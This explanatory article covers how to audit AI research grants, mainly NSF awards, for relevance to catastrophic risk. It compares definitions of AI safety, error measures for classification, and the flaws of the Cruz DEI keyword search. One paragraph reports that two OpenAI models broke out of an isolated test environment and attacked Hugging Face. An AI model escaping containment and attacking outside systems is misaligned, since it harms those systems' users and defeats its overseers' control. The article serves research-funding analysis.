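# Auditing AI research grants for relevance to catastrophic risk

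## What does a grant portfolio audit measure?

A grant portfolio audit measures how a funder's awards divide among defined categories, by number of awards or by money. For funders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, one category is work on catastrophic risk, meaning projects that aim to understand or reduce ways AI could cause very large-scale harm. Experts disagree about the boundaries of that category. An audit usually produces a percentage, which can vary considerably depending on which awards the auditor includes, whether the auditor counts awards or dollars, and how much text the auditor can obtain.

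The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is among the easier funders to audit because it publishes an abstract for every award it has made since 1989.

### From proposal to public record

An NSF award starts as a proposal that a university or other organization submits for a researcher, whom NSF calls the principal investigator. Under the 2023 edition of NSF's guide for applicants, a program officer (the NSF scientist, engineer or educator who handles the proposal) and usually three to ten outside experts reviewed each proposal. Reviewers judge its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). Since December 8, 2025, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) has required only two reviewers for a full proposal, one of whom may be on NSF's own staff. The program officer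 recommends an award or a rejection to a division director. If the proposal is approved, a grants officer then commits the money.

The award abstract, the public summary of the project, comes late in this process. NSF treats it as the agency's own document, though the program officer may ask the principal investigator for help with the abstract and its title. The abstract must describe the project and justify the federal money by explaining how the work serves the national interest, so an auditor reads a research plan mixed with a justification. Part of that justification is the benefit statement, which describes the good the project may do rather than what it will study. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the grantee supplies the abstract, so who wrote the abstracts may explain some of the differences in wording between the two agencies.

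Besides the abstract, NSF publishes each award's title, funding program, program officer, investigators and their institution, dates, any publications, and a report on outcomes. It also publishes the estimated total for the whole project and the funds obligated, meaning the amount NSF has formally committed so far.

The public database doesn't include full proposals or reviews. NSF's *Award Search Overview* describes proposals as the confidential intellectual property of the organizations that submit them, but NSF releases copies of awarded proposals on request, after removing personal and proprietary information, and waives fees under $25. NIH generally releases funded applications and progress reports on the same basis, according to its *Confidentiality, availability of information, privacy act, freedom of information act*. An auditor could request a few dozen proposals to compare with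 their abstracts, but could hardly read thousands. Reviews are harder to get. NSF sends them to the applicant without the reviewers' names, and it once refused to give the chair of the House science committee the review documents for five social science grants, as Yandell reported in *NSF Refuses to Hand Over Reviews*.

### Who wants the number, and why program names do not give it

People who argue about how much to spend on AI safety need to know how much funders already spend. In a white paper for public and philanthropic funders, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) reported that for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI capabilities, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded safety and security research. That ratio leaves out what governments and companies spend on safety, and an audit of public grants would measure part of that spending.

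Advocates in Washington want the government to fund more AI safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, the policy analyst Aaron Dorshow responded by asking Congress to fund research on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). As a first step, Dorshow recommended the U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, a bill that would create prize competitions in interpretability and adversarial robustness.

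Program names are an unreliable guide to how much safety research a portfolio funds. Counting only programs with "safe" or "trustworthy" in their names misses safety work funded elsewhere, and it includes work on other topics, since "trustworthy AI" also covers reliability, security, explanation, privacy and fairness. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of NSF awards from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, found that programs devoted to trustworthy AI came to around $20 million a year, compared with nearly $800 million for all of NSF's AI research.

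NSF's Robust Intelligence program funds AI, machine learning, computer vision, language technology and computational neuroscience in general, though its name suggests a focus on making AI reliable. An auditor who counted the program as safety research would include much of the AI field.

An auditor can't tell from the name of NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program whether its grants are relevant to catastrophic risk. NSF ran the program, now archived, with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It called for systems whose safety researchers could establish with high confidence, and it allowed work on the internal logic of trained models. When NSF announced $10.9 million for eleven projects, most of the summaries concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machinery. One title mentioned generative AI, and another project, on systems that generate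 sequences, included aligning AI with human values among its aims. Whether a safety monitor for self-driving cars counts as helping to prevent a catastrophe depends on how the audit defines that category.

Relevant work is also funded under programs whose names don't indicate it. NSF announced $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform at Northeastern University that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. The award is nearly as large as the eleven safety projects combined, but it is listed under general computer science in *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the award record on HigherGov, a site that collects government awards. In 2015, NSF invited work on AI systems that monitor themselves in *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research*, and routed it through the Robust Intelligence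 program. Sorting by program would therefore group those projects with ordinary computer vision.

### Four choices behind every percentage

An auditor has to decide what to divide by, what to count as relevant, what unit to count in, and what text to read.

The denominator is the full set of AI awards, or AI dollars, that the relevant part belongs to. The $20 million a year in named programs is 2.5% of NSF's roughly $800 million in AI funding. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* gives a figure of about $3.3 billion for all federal non-defense AI research and development in fiscal 2025, and the same $20 million is 0.6% of that. The years differ, so this comparison is only an illustration. The denominator also depends on terminology. NSF's *Super Intelligence*, a page on one of the agency's focus areas, describes NSF as a major federal funder of "SI research". If award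 abstracts start using that term, a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss awards that belong in the denominator, and safety's share will appear to change even if the research has not.

The category needs a codebook, which is a set of written definitions and rules that people or models use to decide which awards belong in it. A project on fair lending software will count under a codebook for trustworthy AI but probably not under one for catastrophic risk.

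An auditor can count awards, dollars or the papers that awards lead to. Counting dollars also requires choosing between announced and obligated amounts. The National Deep Inference Fabric was announced as a $9 million grant, but the HigherGov record shows about $1.6 million obligated at first and $6.2 million by August 2025. Obligated amounts understate the funding of young projects, while announced totals may include money the project never receives.

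Auditors using the same codebook could also classify this award differently depending on which text they read. Its title doesn't mention safety. Its abstract mentions "safety issues" once, in passing, in a list with robustness and impacts on society. In the press release, an NSF program director connected the project with making language models safe and secure.

The following invented portfolio of ten AI awards worth $10 million shows the effect of the unit.

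| Invented award | Amount ($ million) | Relevant to catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI in farming | 4.0 | No |
| University computing cluster | 1.5 | No |
| Faster image recognition | 1.2 | No |
| Translation for rare languages | 0.8 | No |
| Reliable vision for self-driving cars | 0.6 | No |
| AI for reading medical scans | 0.5 | No |
| Fairness of hiring software | 0.5 | No |
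| Detecting deception by language models | 0.4 | Yes |
| Tracing the inner workings of language models | 0.3 | Yes |
| Workshop on loss of human control over AI | 0.2 | Yes |

Three of the ten awards are relevant, which is 30% by number, but they total $0.9 million, which is 9% of the money. A looser codebook that counts the self-driving project as relevant raises these shares to 40% and 15%. If the farming institute spends a quarter of its budget on keeping AI agents under human control, an auditor using the original codebook gets 49% of the money by counting the whole institute as relevant and 19% by counting only that quarter. When award sizes are skewed, one decision about a large award can affect the result more than all the other decisions combined.

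In real portfolios, AI's share of grants sometimes differs from its share of the money. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined US government grants from 2017 to May 2023. AI accounted for 23% of the grants to companies but 11% of the money they received. Across all recipients, it accounted for about 9% of grants and 8% of the money.

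### Four methods and how to score them

Auditors have four main ways of finding relevant awards. In a keyword search, the auditor flags every award whose text contains chosen terms. In expert reading, specialists read abstracts and assign each to a category. In language-model classification, a large language model uses the codebook to categorize each text. In output tracing, the auditor uses funding acknowledgements, which name the grants behind a publication, to see what the money produced.

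All four make mistakes, which a few standard measures describe. Suppose 50 of a funder's 1,000 AI awards concern catastrophic risk. The base rate, the share of all awards that are relevant, is 5%. A keyword search flags 80 awards, of which 40 are relevant. Precision, the share of flagged awards that are relevant, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall, the share of relevant awards that the search flagged, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. A reader who treated the flagged share as the base rate would report 8% instead of 5%.

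Precision depends on the base rate, so it can be low when relevant awards are rare. The search above wrongly flagged 40 of the 950 irrelevant awards, about 4%. If it were applied with the same error rates to another portfolio of 1,000 awards, only 10 of them relevant, it would find 8 of those and wrongly flag about 42 others. Precision would fall to 16%, and the search would flag 5% of the portfolio when only 1% is relevant. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a precision figure from one funder's portfolio holds for another's, although known error rates allow a correction.

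The auditor can only work out precision and recall with a set of correct answers, which usually means human judgments, and human judges differ. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two coders after removing the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts read the same 100 abstracts and each mark 10 as relevant. They both mark the same 6, each marks 4 that the other does not, and both reject the other 86, so they agree on 92. Two experts who each marked 10% of abstracts at random would still agree on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. If each expert had marked 50 abstracts as relevant, with the same 92% agreement, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. Raw agreement on a rare category is therefore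 almost no evidence that the codebook works. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the experts are right, because two experts with the same misconception can agree perfectly.

### The available data and their gaps

The public award search is enough for an audit of NSF alone. It accepts phrases, wildcards and the operators AND, OR and NOT, and NSF recommends using exact program names or codes to find a program's awards. Exports are limited to 3,000 results, so an auditor who needs more must split the search or download whole fiscal years. A separate API returns 25 records at a time. NSF says the API's coverage starts in 2007, which should be early enough for most studies of recent AI.

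Comparing agencies requires a database that covers many of them, such as Dimensions, a commercial product. The company Digital Science builds it by gathering grant records from public sites and assigning each a field of research. Schoeberl and Dohmen examined 235,692 competitive grants in Dimensions from 45 US agencies and found 19,459 in AI. About 8,800 of those came from NSF, 2,300 from the Navy and 2,000 from NIH.

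The study gives a good picture of where AI grants are, but its definition of AI is imprecise. It uses the field "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", so the denominator includes image work that many people would not call AI. Proprietary software assigns the fields. Schoeberl and Dohmen read a random sample of 200 grants and judged the labels reliable enough for their purpose, but they published no precision or recall, and a sample of that size would contain only about 17 AI grants. Agencies also differ in how specifically they report funders, and some defense awards list only the Department of Defense. The study treats AI as a single category. Schoeberl and Dohmen called for further research on which topics within AI, such as catastrophic risk, each agency funds.

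Buck and Marcum (2025) point out that public databases cover funded projects and leave out rejected applications. According to its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)*, NSF expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals in fiscal 2024 and make more than 12,900 awards, so roughly seven proposals in ten would leave no public abstract. If an auditor finds few awards on catastrophic risk, the funder may have turned such work down, or researchers may seldom have proposed it. The first problem calls for changing the selection and the second for inviting more applications, but an outsider cannot tell from the public record which is needed.

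## Which research should count as relevant to catastrophic risk?

Auditors have no standard definition of research relevant to catastrophic risk. They can borrow from several organizations' and researchers' definitions of related categories, such as trustworthy AI and AI safety, but these differ enough that a grant can count under one and not under another.

### Four definitions in use

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system works accurately and consistently, doesn't endanger people, property or the environment, and withstands attacks and unexpected events. The people responsible for it are open about how it works and answer for what it does, and users can make sense of its outputs. The system also protects privacy and limits harmful bias.

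Parts of NIST's list overlap with work on catastrophic risk. Under safety, NIST includes real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly. Under security, it includes adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) and the theft of models. But NIST wrote the list for organizations that build or use AI, not for classifying research, so it has no exclusions and no minimum severity. A project that makes a shopping recommender slightly more accurate could qualify as "valid and reliable".

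The seven characteristics don't mention weapons or other dangerous capabilities. A separate NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI, for example to make a weapon. NIST opened the draft for public comment in November 2026. The list of characteristics may change, because the framework it comes from, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If a new version narrows the fairness characteristic, an audit that follows it could show a fall in trustworthy AI research even though the grants haven't changed.

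The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a project of CSET, the Georgetown center that published *Spurring Science*. ETO needed a definition of AI safety research for a public database of research trends, so CSET staff drafted one, used it to label articles, and revised it over several rounds. It defines safety research as research focused on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse ..." in real-world conditions. Where developers don't state their intentions, ETO assumes they don't want results a reasonable person would condemn. Under this definition, a credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates by race has therefore failed at its intended function.

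ETO's definition covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, monitoring and control, and testing in deployment environments. It usually leaves out privacy-preserving machine learning, general improvements in accuracy, philosophical argument about what fairness means, research agendas, and AI tools for safety problems in other fields, such as crime prevention. It also leaves out indirect effects on society, such as widespread AI destabilizing some governments. Public policy research is less likely to qualify, and the rule is to exclude any article whose relevance is unclear. Some of these exclusions would remove work on catastrophic risk. For instance, a workshop that produced a research agenda on loss of human control over AI would probably not count.

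In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a narrower definition to classify papers from ten AI conferences, although they are critical of it. They took it from the safety field's research agendas and the safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. It covers research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. It also covers research on autonomous capabilities, catastrophic risk, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

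Their codebook puts each paper in exactly one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It has specific rules for borderline cases:

- Adversarial robustness is safety for language models and AI agents, but reliability for narrow vision models.
- Interpretability is safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even if the model is a toy one. Explanations meant for people affected by a decision are ethics.
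- Methods for private training are ethics. Attacks that extract training data from large language models are safety.
- Social bias in language models is ethics, unless the paper studies it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, for example by testing guardrails.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) tracks papers at three large machine-learning conferences and sorts them into four similar classes, with safety papers in a class called "frontier & misalignment". It divides the safety papers among 17 topics, including interpretability, alignment training, dangerous-capability tests, policy and biological risk. It also scores each paper on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety. It describes the boundary between safety and work on reliability and fairness as inherently fuzzy, and includes the classifier's published reasoning for every paper so that others can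 check it.

Two codebooks with similar class names can cover different work. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. In Silva and Oduro's data for 2020, all work on robustness, defenses, capability control and threat modeling made up 18% of safety papers, while interpretability and related work made up 56%. The two projects cover different conferences, but the gap suggests that the tracker includes some robustness research that Silva and Oduro would class as reliability.

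### Five projects under the four definitions

The table applies each definition to five invented projects. Nobody wrote these definitions for grant abstracts, so some entries are inferences, especially those for the tracker, which follow from its lists of classes and topics.

| Invented project | NIST | ETO | Silva and Oduro | Conference tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car's vision system accurate when someone alters a road sign | Yes | Yes | No (reliability) | Unclear |
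| Tracing how a language model's internal computations produce its answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reducing racial bias in software that approves loans | Yes | Yes | No (ethics) | No (ethics) |
| Training a model on hospital records without exposing any patient's data | Yes | Usually no | No (ethics) | Probably no |
| Measuring how much a language model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen | Unclear | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |

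If each project had a $1 million grant, 40% of the funding would count as relevant under Silva and Oduro's definition and at least 80% under NIST's. Only the interpretability project clearly counts under all four definitions.

The pathogen project has the most direct connection to catastrophe, but it is the hardest to classify under the two broad definitions, which may not cover everything a narrower definition does. It could fit NIST's safety characteristic because a pathogen endangers life, but NIST's advice on safety draws on fields such as transportation and healthcare, where the usual concern is accidents rather than malicious users. Under ETO's definition, its classification depends on whether harm done by a user is a direct side effect of the AI system, and on whether a laboratory study counts as testing in a deployment environment.

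### Main aim, degree of relevance, and purpose

A codebook also needs a rule for projects that are only partly about the category. ETO requires the main subject to qualify, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise irrelevant article isn't enough. Silva and Oduro are more lenient. Their language-model classifier gives each candidate paper a 1 if the safety or ethics concern is a side note, a 2 if it is a co-equal goal, and a 3 if it is the primary goal. They keep papers that score 2 or 3. About 69% of the papers marked as safety in an initial screen met this threshold.

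That score was also the least reliable label in the study. When a second language model applied the same rule to a sample of papers, the two agreed on 85% of them, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers pass. One of the study's authors reviewed 34 disagreements and sided with the original model in 29, which suggests the second model made more of the mistakes.

For large grants, the choice of rule can greatly change how much money is counted as relevant. If a quarter of the hypothetical farming institute's work is relevant, a main-aim rule counts none of its $4 million and an any-contribution rule counts all of it. Splitting the budget is more accurate, but the auditor needs figures that the abstract may not include.

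A graded score keeps more information than a yes or no. Suppose an auditor scores 200 AI awards from 1 to 7, and six awards get a 6 or 7, 14 get a 4 or 5, and 30 get a 2 or 3. The relevant share is 3% with a cutoff of 6, 10% with a cutoff of 4, and 25% with a cutoff of 2. Publishing all three figures lets readers pick the cutoff they find reasonable. Averaging the scores would be a mistake, since a project that scores 6 isn't necessarily three times as relevant as one that scores 2.

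The tracker's rubric measures only how central safety is to a paper, and a paper can be entirely about safety yet do little to prevent a catastrophe. The tracker's creators wanted to score relevance to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), but they found that language models judge this poorly and that human judgments can also be contradictory.

Experts also disagree about related questions. The AI developer Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-generated research proposals, and built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals. Although Anthropic kept pairs on which agreement was high, it estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's choices only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers were judging which proposals they preferred, so the figure doesn't carry over directly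 to catastrophic-risk relevance, but it suggests that an auditor should expect even specialists to disagree.

Auditors also have to choose whether to judge a project by its stated purpose or by its likely effect. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) relied partly on purpose in their review of the safety literature, *AI Safety for Everyone*, excluding papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. An advantage of using purpose is that an auditor can find it in the text. But two teams can plan the same experiments and describe them differently, and the agency itself may have worded the justification in an NSF abstract. Relevant work can also leave its purpose unstated. In Silva and Oduro's study, 37% of the safety papers described no harm in their abstracts.

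Judging research by its likely effect on catastrophic risk would include useful work however its authors describe it, but auditors would need a theory of how catastrophes happen. Someone who expects disaster from engineered pathogens will rank grants differently from someone who expects AI systems to escape human control. The effects of technical work are also hard to foresee. Research on altered road signs might produce methods that later protect language models from attack, and interpretability research might help developers build more capable systems as well as safer ones.

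A workable compromise is to judge a project by what it will study. ETO comes close to this by requiring subject matter "directly and proximately related" to how AI systems perform in use. For catastrophic risk, the auditor could ask whether the project will measure, explain or change a behavior, capability or use of AI that could lead to very large-scale harm. People will still dispute which behaviors, capabilities and uses qualify, but if the auditor lists them, people can see and debate the choices.

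### The dispute over breadth

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for a broad definition of AI safety. They think that tying the field to existential risk can exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt that risk. Their evidence is a review of 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, selected from about 2,800 search results. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Others covered monitoring, poorly specified systems and adversarial attacks, and some discussed existential risk directly. They see this research as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and they hope that a broader framing will attract more people and funding. They say that existential risk still deserves study.

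The review shows that researchers do a great deal of safety work that has little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence of what share of safety work this is, because the share depends partly on the search terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in plenty of ordinary robustness research. They also ran the search in November 2023, before research on the safety of language models grew rapidly.

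The main problem with using a broad category in an audit is that it can't show whether anyone is studying severe risks. A funder could double its grants for car vision and fair lending, cancel its only study of pathogen risks, and still report an increase in safety research. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, only 27% were safety under Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, while 31% were reliability and 32% were general machine learning. Most of the difference seems to come from the definitions, though errors by the language models in both studies may explain some of it.

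Even the narrow category may contain little work on the most severe risks. Silva and Oduro found that 28 of their 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about control (preventing harm from AI systems that may be misaligned), scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, or biological risk. They describe these 28 as the research on catastrophic risk, a strict reading that leaves out all the work on interpretability and on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check). Some researchers pursue both because they fear losing control of AI. Counting even a tenth of the 761 interpretability papers as relevant would make the total almost four times as large.

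Silva and Oduro nevertheless object to the narrow definition as an account of what safety means. They argue that anti-Black racism has had catastrophic effects, and that under a definition built around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, some people's suffering counts as bias rather than catastrophe. Only 8 of the papers they classified as safety mention race, and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their own rules classify most bias research as ethics. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, regardless of class, and found that only 3 described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others had found that safety measures themselves, such as toxicity filters and alignment training, harm speakers of African American English.

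This is a good reason not to report a narrow share under the name "safety", since readers may conclude that other harms don't matter. That concern is weaker for an audit labeled as covering catastrophic risk, which doesn't claim to include everything important. But the auditor still has to say what makes a harm catastrophic, including whether it must come from a single event or can build up over years through millions of decisions about loans, jobs and medical care. The frontier-safety definition lists kinds of danger and sets no minimum number of people harmed. If the audit judges harms by severity, its codebook should state a threshold and apply it to discrimination as well as to weapons. A study of one bank's lending software would probably fall below that threshold, but a study of biased software that decides who gets treatment across a country might not.

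### Nested categories

Auditors can handle the dispute by reporting separate shares for three nested categories: all trustworthy AI research, the AI safety research within it, and the safety research that concerns catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro allow for something similar, since readers who prefer a broader definition can add the paper's reliability class to its safety class.

The existing definitions don't fit inside one another, so an auditor using them for this scheme needs to add a clause to each broader definition that admits everything in the narrower ones. Silva and Oduro's safety class includes policy, strategy and forecasting, much of which ETO would exclude, and pathogen tests have no clear place among NIST's characteristics. Without the added clause, some awards would be in the smallest category but missing from the larger ones.

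With that clause, all five invented projects count as trustworthy AI. Four count as AI safety if the auditor follows ETO in leaving out private training. The pathogen project counts as catastrophic-risk research, and so does the interpretability project if the auditor accepts general research on how language models work. The three shares are 100%, 80%, and either 20% or 40%. Reporting all three gives a broad count to people who want one and lets critics see whether growth in the total comes from work on severe risks. The auditor still has to defend the boundary of the smallest category, because including the interpretability project doubles its share.

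Nesting only partly answers Silva and Oduro's objection, because a scheme with weapons at the center and discrimination at the edge keeps the ranking they oppose. Separate tags would avoid this. For each award, the auditor would record the kinds of harm studied (such as discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents, misuse or loss of control), the scale of that harm, and the type of AI system. A project on toxicity filters that wrongly flag African American English could then count under both discrimination and language-model safeguards, whereas with exclusive classes the auditor would have to pick one. Readers could add up the awards that fit their own definition.

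Tags take more work than nested categories, and some will apply to so few awards that a handful of mistakes changes the result. Tags also overlap, so adding them together would count some awards twice. Under either system, a funder can advertise whichever total looks best, but publishing the labels for every award would let outsiders recalculate the shares.

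## How well do keyword searches find the right grants?

A keyword search is usually the quickest way to sort thousands of awards. The auditor lists search terms, and a program flags every award whose title or abstract contains one of them. The auditor then narrows the results, for instance by requiring two matches or excluding phrases with an unrelated meaning, and reads some of the remaining awards. The Federation of American Scientists used search terms in its study of NSF's trustworthy AI awards. If the auditor publishes the terms and the rules for narrowing the results, anyone with the same data can repeat the search.

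The drawback is that the program matches words rather than meanings, and AI safety researchers use many words that are common in other fields. These are titles of real NSF and NIH awards:

| Search term | Award title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| align* | Supporting Talent with Aligned Resources for STEM Students | Scholarships at four colleges in Montana |
| control | Control of dentate gyrus function and context discrimination by CKK+ interneurons | How the brain keeps similar memories apart |
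| safety | Biomarker and Safety Study of Clozapine in Benign Ethnic Neutropenia | A schizophrenia drug in people with low white-cell counts |

"Robust" causes similar trouble. If the search covers program names, it will return everything NSF funds through Robust Intelligence, its general AI program.

An auditor can avoid grants about brain cells and drug trials by searching only AI awards, but the search terms are ambiguous there too. "Alignment" can mean matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation, and "control" often means steering a robot. Requiring two terms together helps only somewhat. NSF funded a center called Building Reliable Advances and Innovations in Neurotechnology, whose abstract mentions the safety of neurotechnology and, separately, "ethical artificial intelligence", so a search for "safety" and "artificial intelligence" would flag it. Excluding terms can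 also remove relevant grants. An auditor who drops every award containing "robot" to get rid of factory automation would also lose a study of language models that operate robots.

Searches can be imprecise even when the subject has a distinctive name. In *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* (2026), a study of grants on blood clots in veins, a database search returned 2,130 NIH grants. A language model judged only 52% of them relevant.

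### The Cruz search of NSF awards

The best-documented test of a keyword search on NSF awards concerned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), not AI. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz and the Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on NSF grants that, in their view, promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas. Staff counted the most common words and phrases in NSF's project descriptions, picked out those they associated with DEI, and added terms from two DEI glossaries. The list had 699 terms in five groups: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. Staff then narrowed the awards in steps.

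| Step | Awards left |
|---|---|
| All NSF awards from January 20, 2021 to April 4, 2024 | 32,198 |
| Keep awards with at least one term | 29,099 |
| Remove awards with only one term | 25,981 |
| Keep awards that pass a spreadsheet formula for DEI phrases | 12,295 |
| Remove awards with only one term, again | 6,580 |
| Remove scientific uses of ambiguous words such as "barrier" | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 awards and remove 31 | 3,483 |

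Cruz released the full list in February 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF* put the total at over 3,400 grants worth more than $2.05 billion.

Nine in ten NSF awards contained at least one of the 699 terms, which include common words such as "status", "institutional", "historically" and "political", so the terms alone excluded few awards. The result depends mostly on later filters, which removed more than 25,000 awards and which outsiders can't reproduce. In an April 2025 staff review, the House Science Committee Democrats pointed out that the Republican staff had not disclosed the spreadsheet formula or the list of ambiguous words, and had not defined the "true scientific purpose" that exempted an award.

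The committee filtered out awards with a single match twice, and this step may also contain a mistake. Hicks (2025), in *Weaponized metascience*, noted that the second pass should have removed nothing, because the first had already removed every such award. Yet it removed 5,715 awards, compared with 3,118 in the first. Hicks suspected a serious error in either the reporting or the analysis scripts. The discrepancy could also be innocent if the spreadsheet formula changed what counted as a match between the two passes. For example, an award tagged for "cultural" and "bias" would have two matches at first, but only one after the formula joined them into "cultural bias". The committee's description is too brief to show which explanation is right.

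### How many of the flagged awards belonged

ProPublica reporters soon found awards on the list that had nothing to do with DEI. They had an OpenAI model look for DEI themes in all the descriptions, then read many of the awards for which it found none. One $470,000 award paid for research on how mint plants evolved and spread between continents. It seems to have matched because plants "diversify" and the project would support a young female scientist. A biosensor project used "POC" to mean "point of care", not "people of color", and used "barrier" for a part of the device. A flood-prevention project may have matched because of NSF's standard description of the funding program, which also appears in more than two dozen other awards on the list. ProPublica was looking for errors, so its examples help explain the errors but can't show how common they are.

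For *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander read a random sample of 100 awards from the database. He judged that 40 fit Cruz's description, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. That puts the database's estimated precision, the share of its awards that fit the description, at 40%, or 60% if all the borderline awards count. Alexander thought the borderline ratings were too generous, so 40% is the fairer summary.

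With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for that 40% runs from about 31% to 50%, or roughly 1,100 to 1,700 correct awards across the whole database. The interval covers only sampling error. Alexander was the only reader, spent about an hour on all 100 abstracts, and published no codebook, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. The estimate also covers the number of awards, not the money, since a small workshop counts as much as a large center.

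Alexander attributed roughly 90% of the errors to sentences about how the project would benefit women or minorities, often through outreach. The description of one award, for research on security flaws in devices that run without batteries, ended with a plan to "promote equitable outcomes for women in computer science" through a school program. Most of the other errors came from scientific vocabulary. A study of beetle horns, for example, mentioned "cis-regulatory" genes and the diversity of the beetles.

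A 2010 law requires NSF to consider the broader impacts of every proposal, and it lists wider participation by women and underrepresented groups among the accepted goals. Applicants therefore probably added the outreach sentences to meet this requirement, not to please the Biden administration as Alexander assumed. The House Science Committee Democrats concluded that most of the flagged awards had matched because of their broader-impacts text, not the research itself. They had an obvious interest in discrediting the list and supported this claim with examples, so Alexander's random sample is better evidence, but the two checks agree on the main cause.

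In their own check, the Republican staff read 1,461 of the last 3,514 awards, including all those over $1 million, and rejected only 2%, whereas Alexander rejected 40%. They may have read carelessly, but they also seem to have counted any project that included plans to promote diversity. Their report criticizes a study of carbon storage in the South Pacific for including such plans. By that standard, many of Alexander's false matches are correct. The committee published a term list but no codebook, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from mistakes.

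The Democratic staff also found that 14% of the award descriptions were duplicates. When several universities collaborate, NSF may give each its own award for the same project. The Republican report describes one such project, on how biology courses teach sex and gender, for which three universities received a combined $569,851. An auditor can add up the money from all three awards but should count them as one project.

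A search for AI safety research would have similar problems with benefit statements. An abstract about faster image recognition might have only one sentence saying the work will make AI safer. Dropping the last sentence of each abstract wouldn't reliably fix this, because benefit statements can appear elsewhere. In the award on memory and brain cells, the outreach plans come between a general introduction and the technical details. Someone would have to mark the benefit statement in each abstract, or train software to do so, before the auditor could search the research plan alone.

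### Why a search works better as a first pass

The Cruz search flagged 10.8% of NSF's awards. If 40% of those were flagged correctly, that is about 1,390 awards, or 4.3% of the total. (Alexander's post gives 2% to 3%, which is too low if the unit is awards.) Assuming the search missed nothing, the flagged share was therefore two and a half times the true share.

If the auditor reads the flagged awards before counting them, low precision mostly just adds reading time. At Alexander's pace, one person could have read the entire Cruz list in about 35 hours. The roughly 8,800 NSF grants in AI that Schoeberl and Dohmen counted would take about 90 hours at that pace, or more than 700 hours at a more careful five minutes each. An auditor with a small team could therefore read all of a single agency's AI awards, and would use a keyword search mainly to decide what to read first.

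Low precision matters more when officials act on the matches. *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (University of Florida College of Education, 2026) reports that NSF told a court it had taken the search terms it used in terminating grants directly from the Cruz report.

### The awards that a search misses

ProPublica, Alexander and the Democratic staff all started from the list of flagged awards. Their checks give evidence about the search's precision but can't measure its recall, because the list excludes any relevant awards the search missed. The search left out 28,715 awards. Two of its filters removed 8,833 of these for having only one match. Some of those 8,833 could have been entirely about DEI but used only one listed term.

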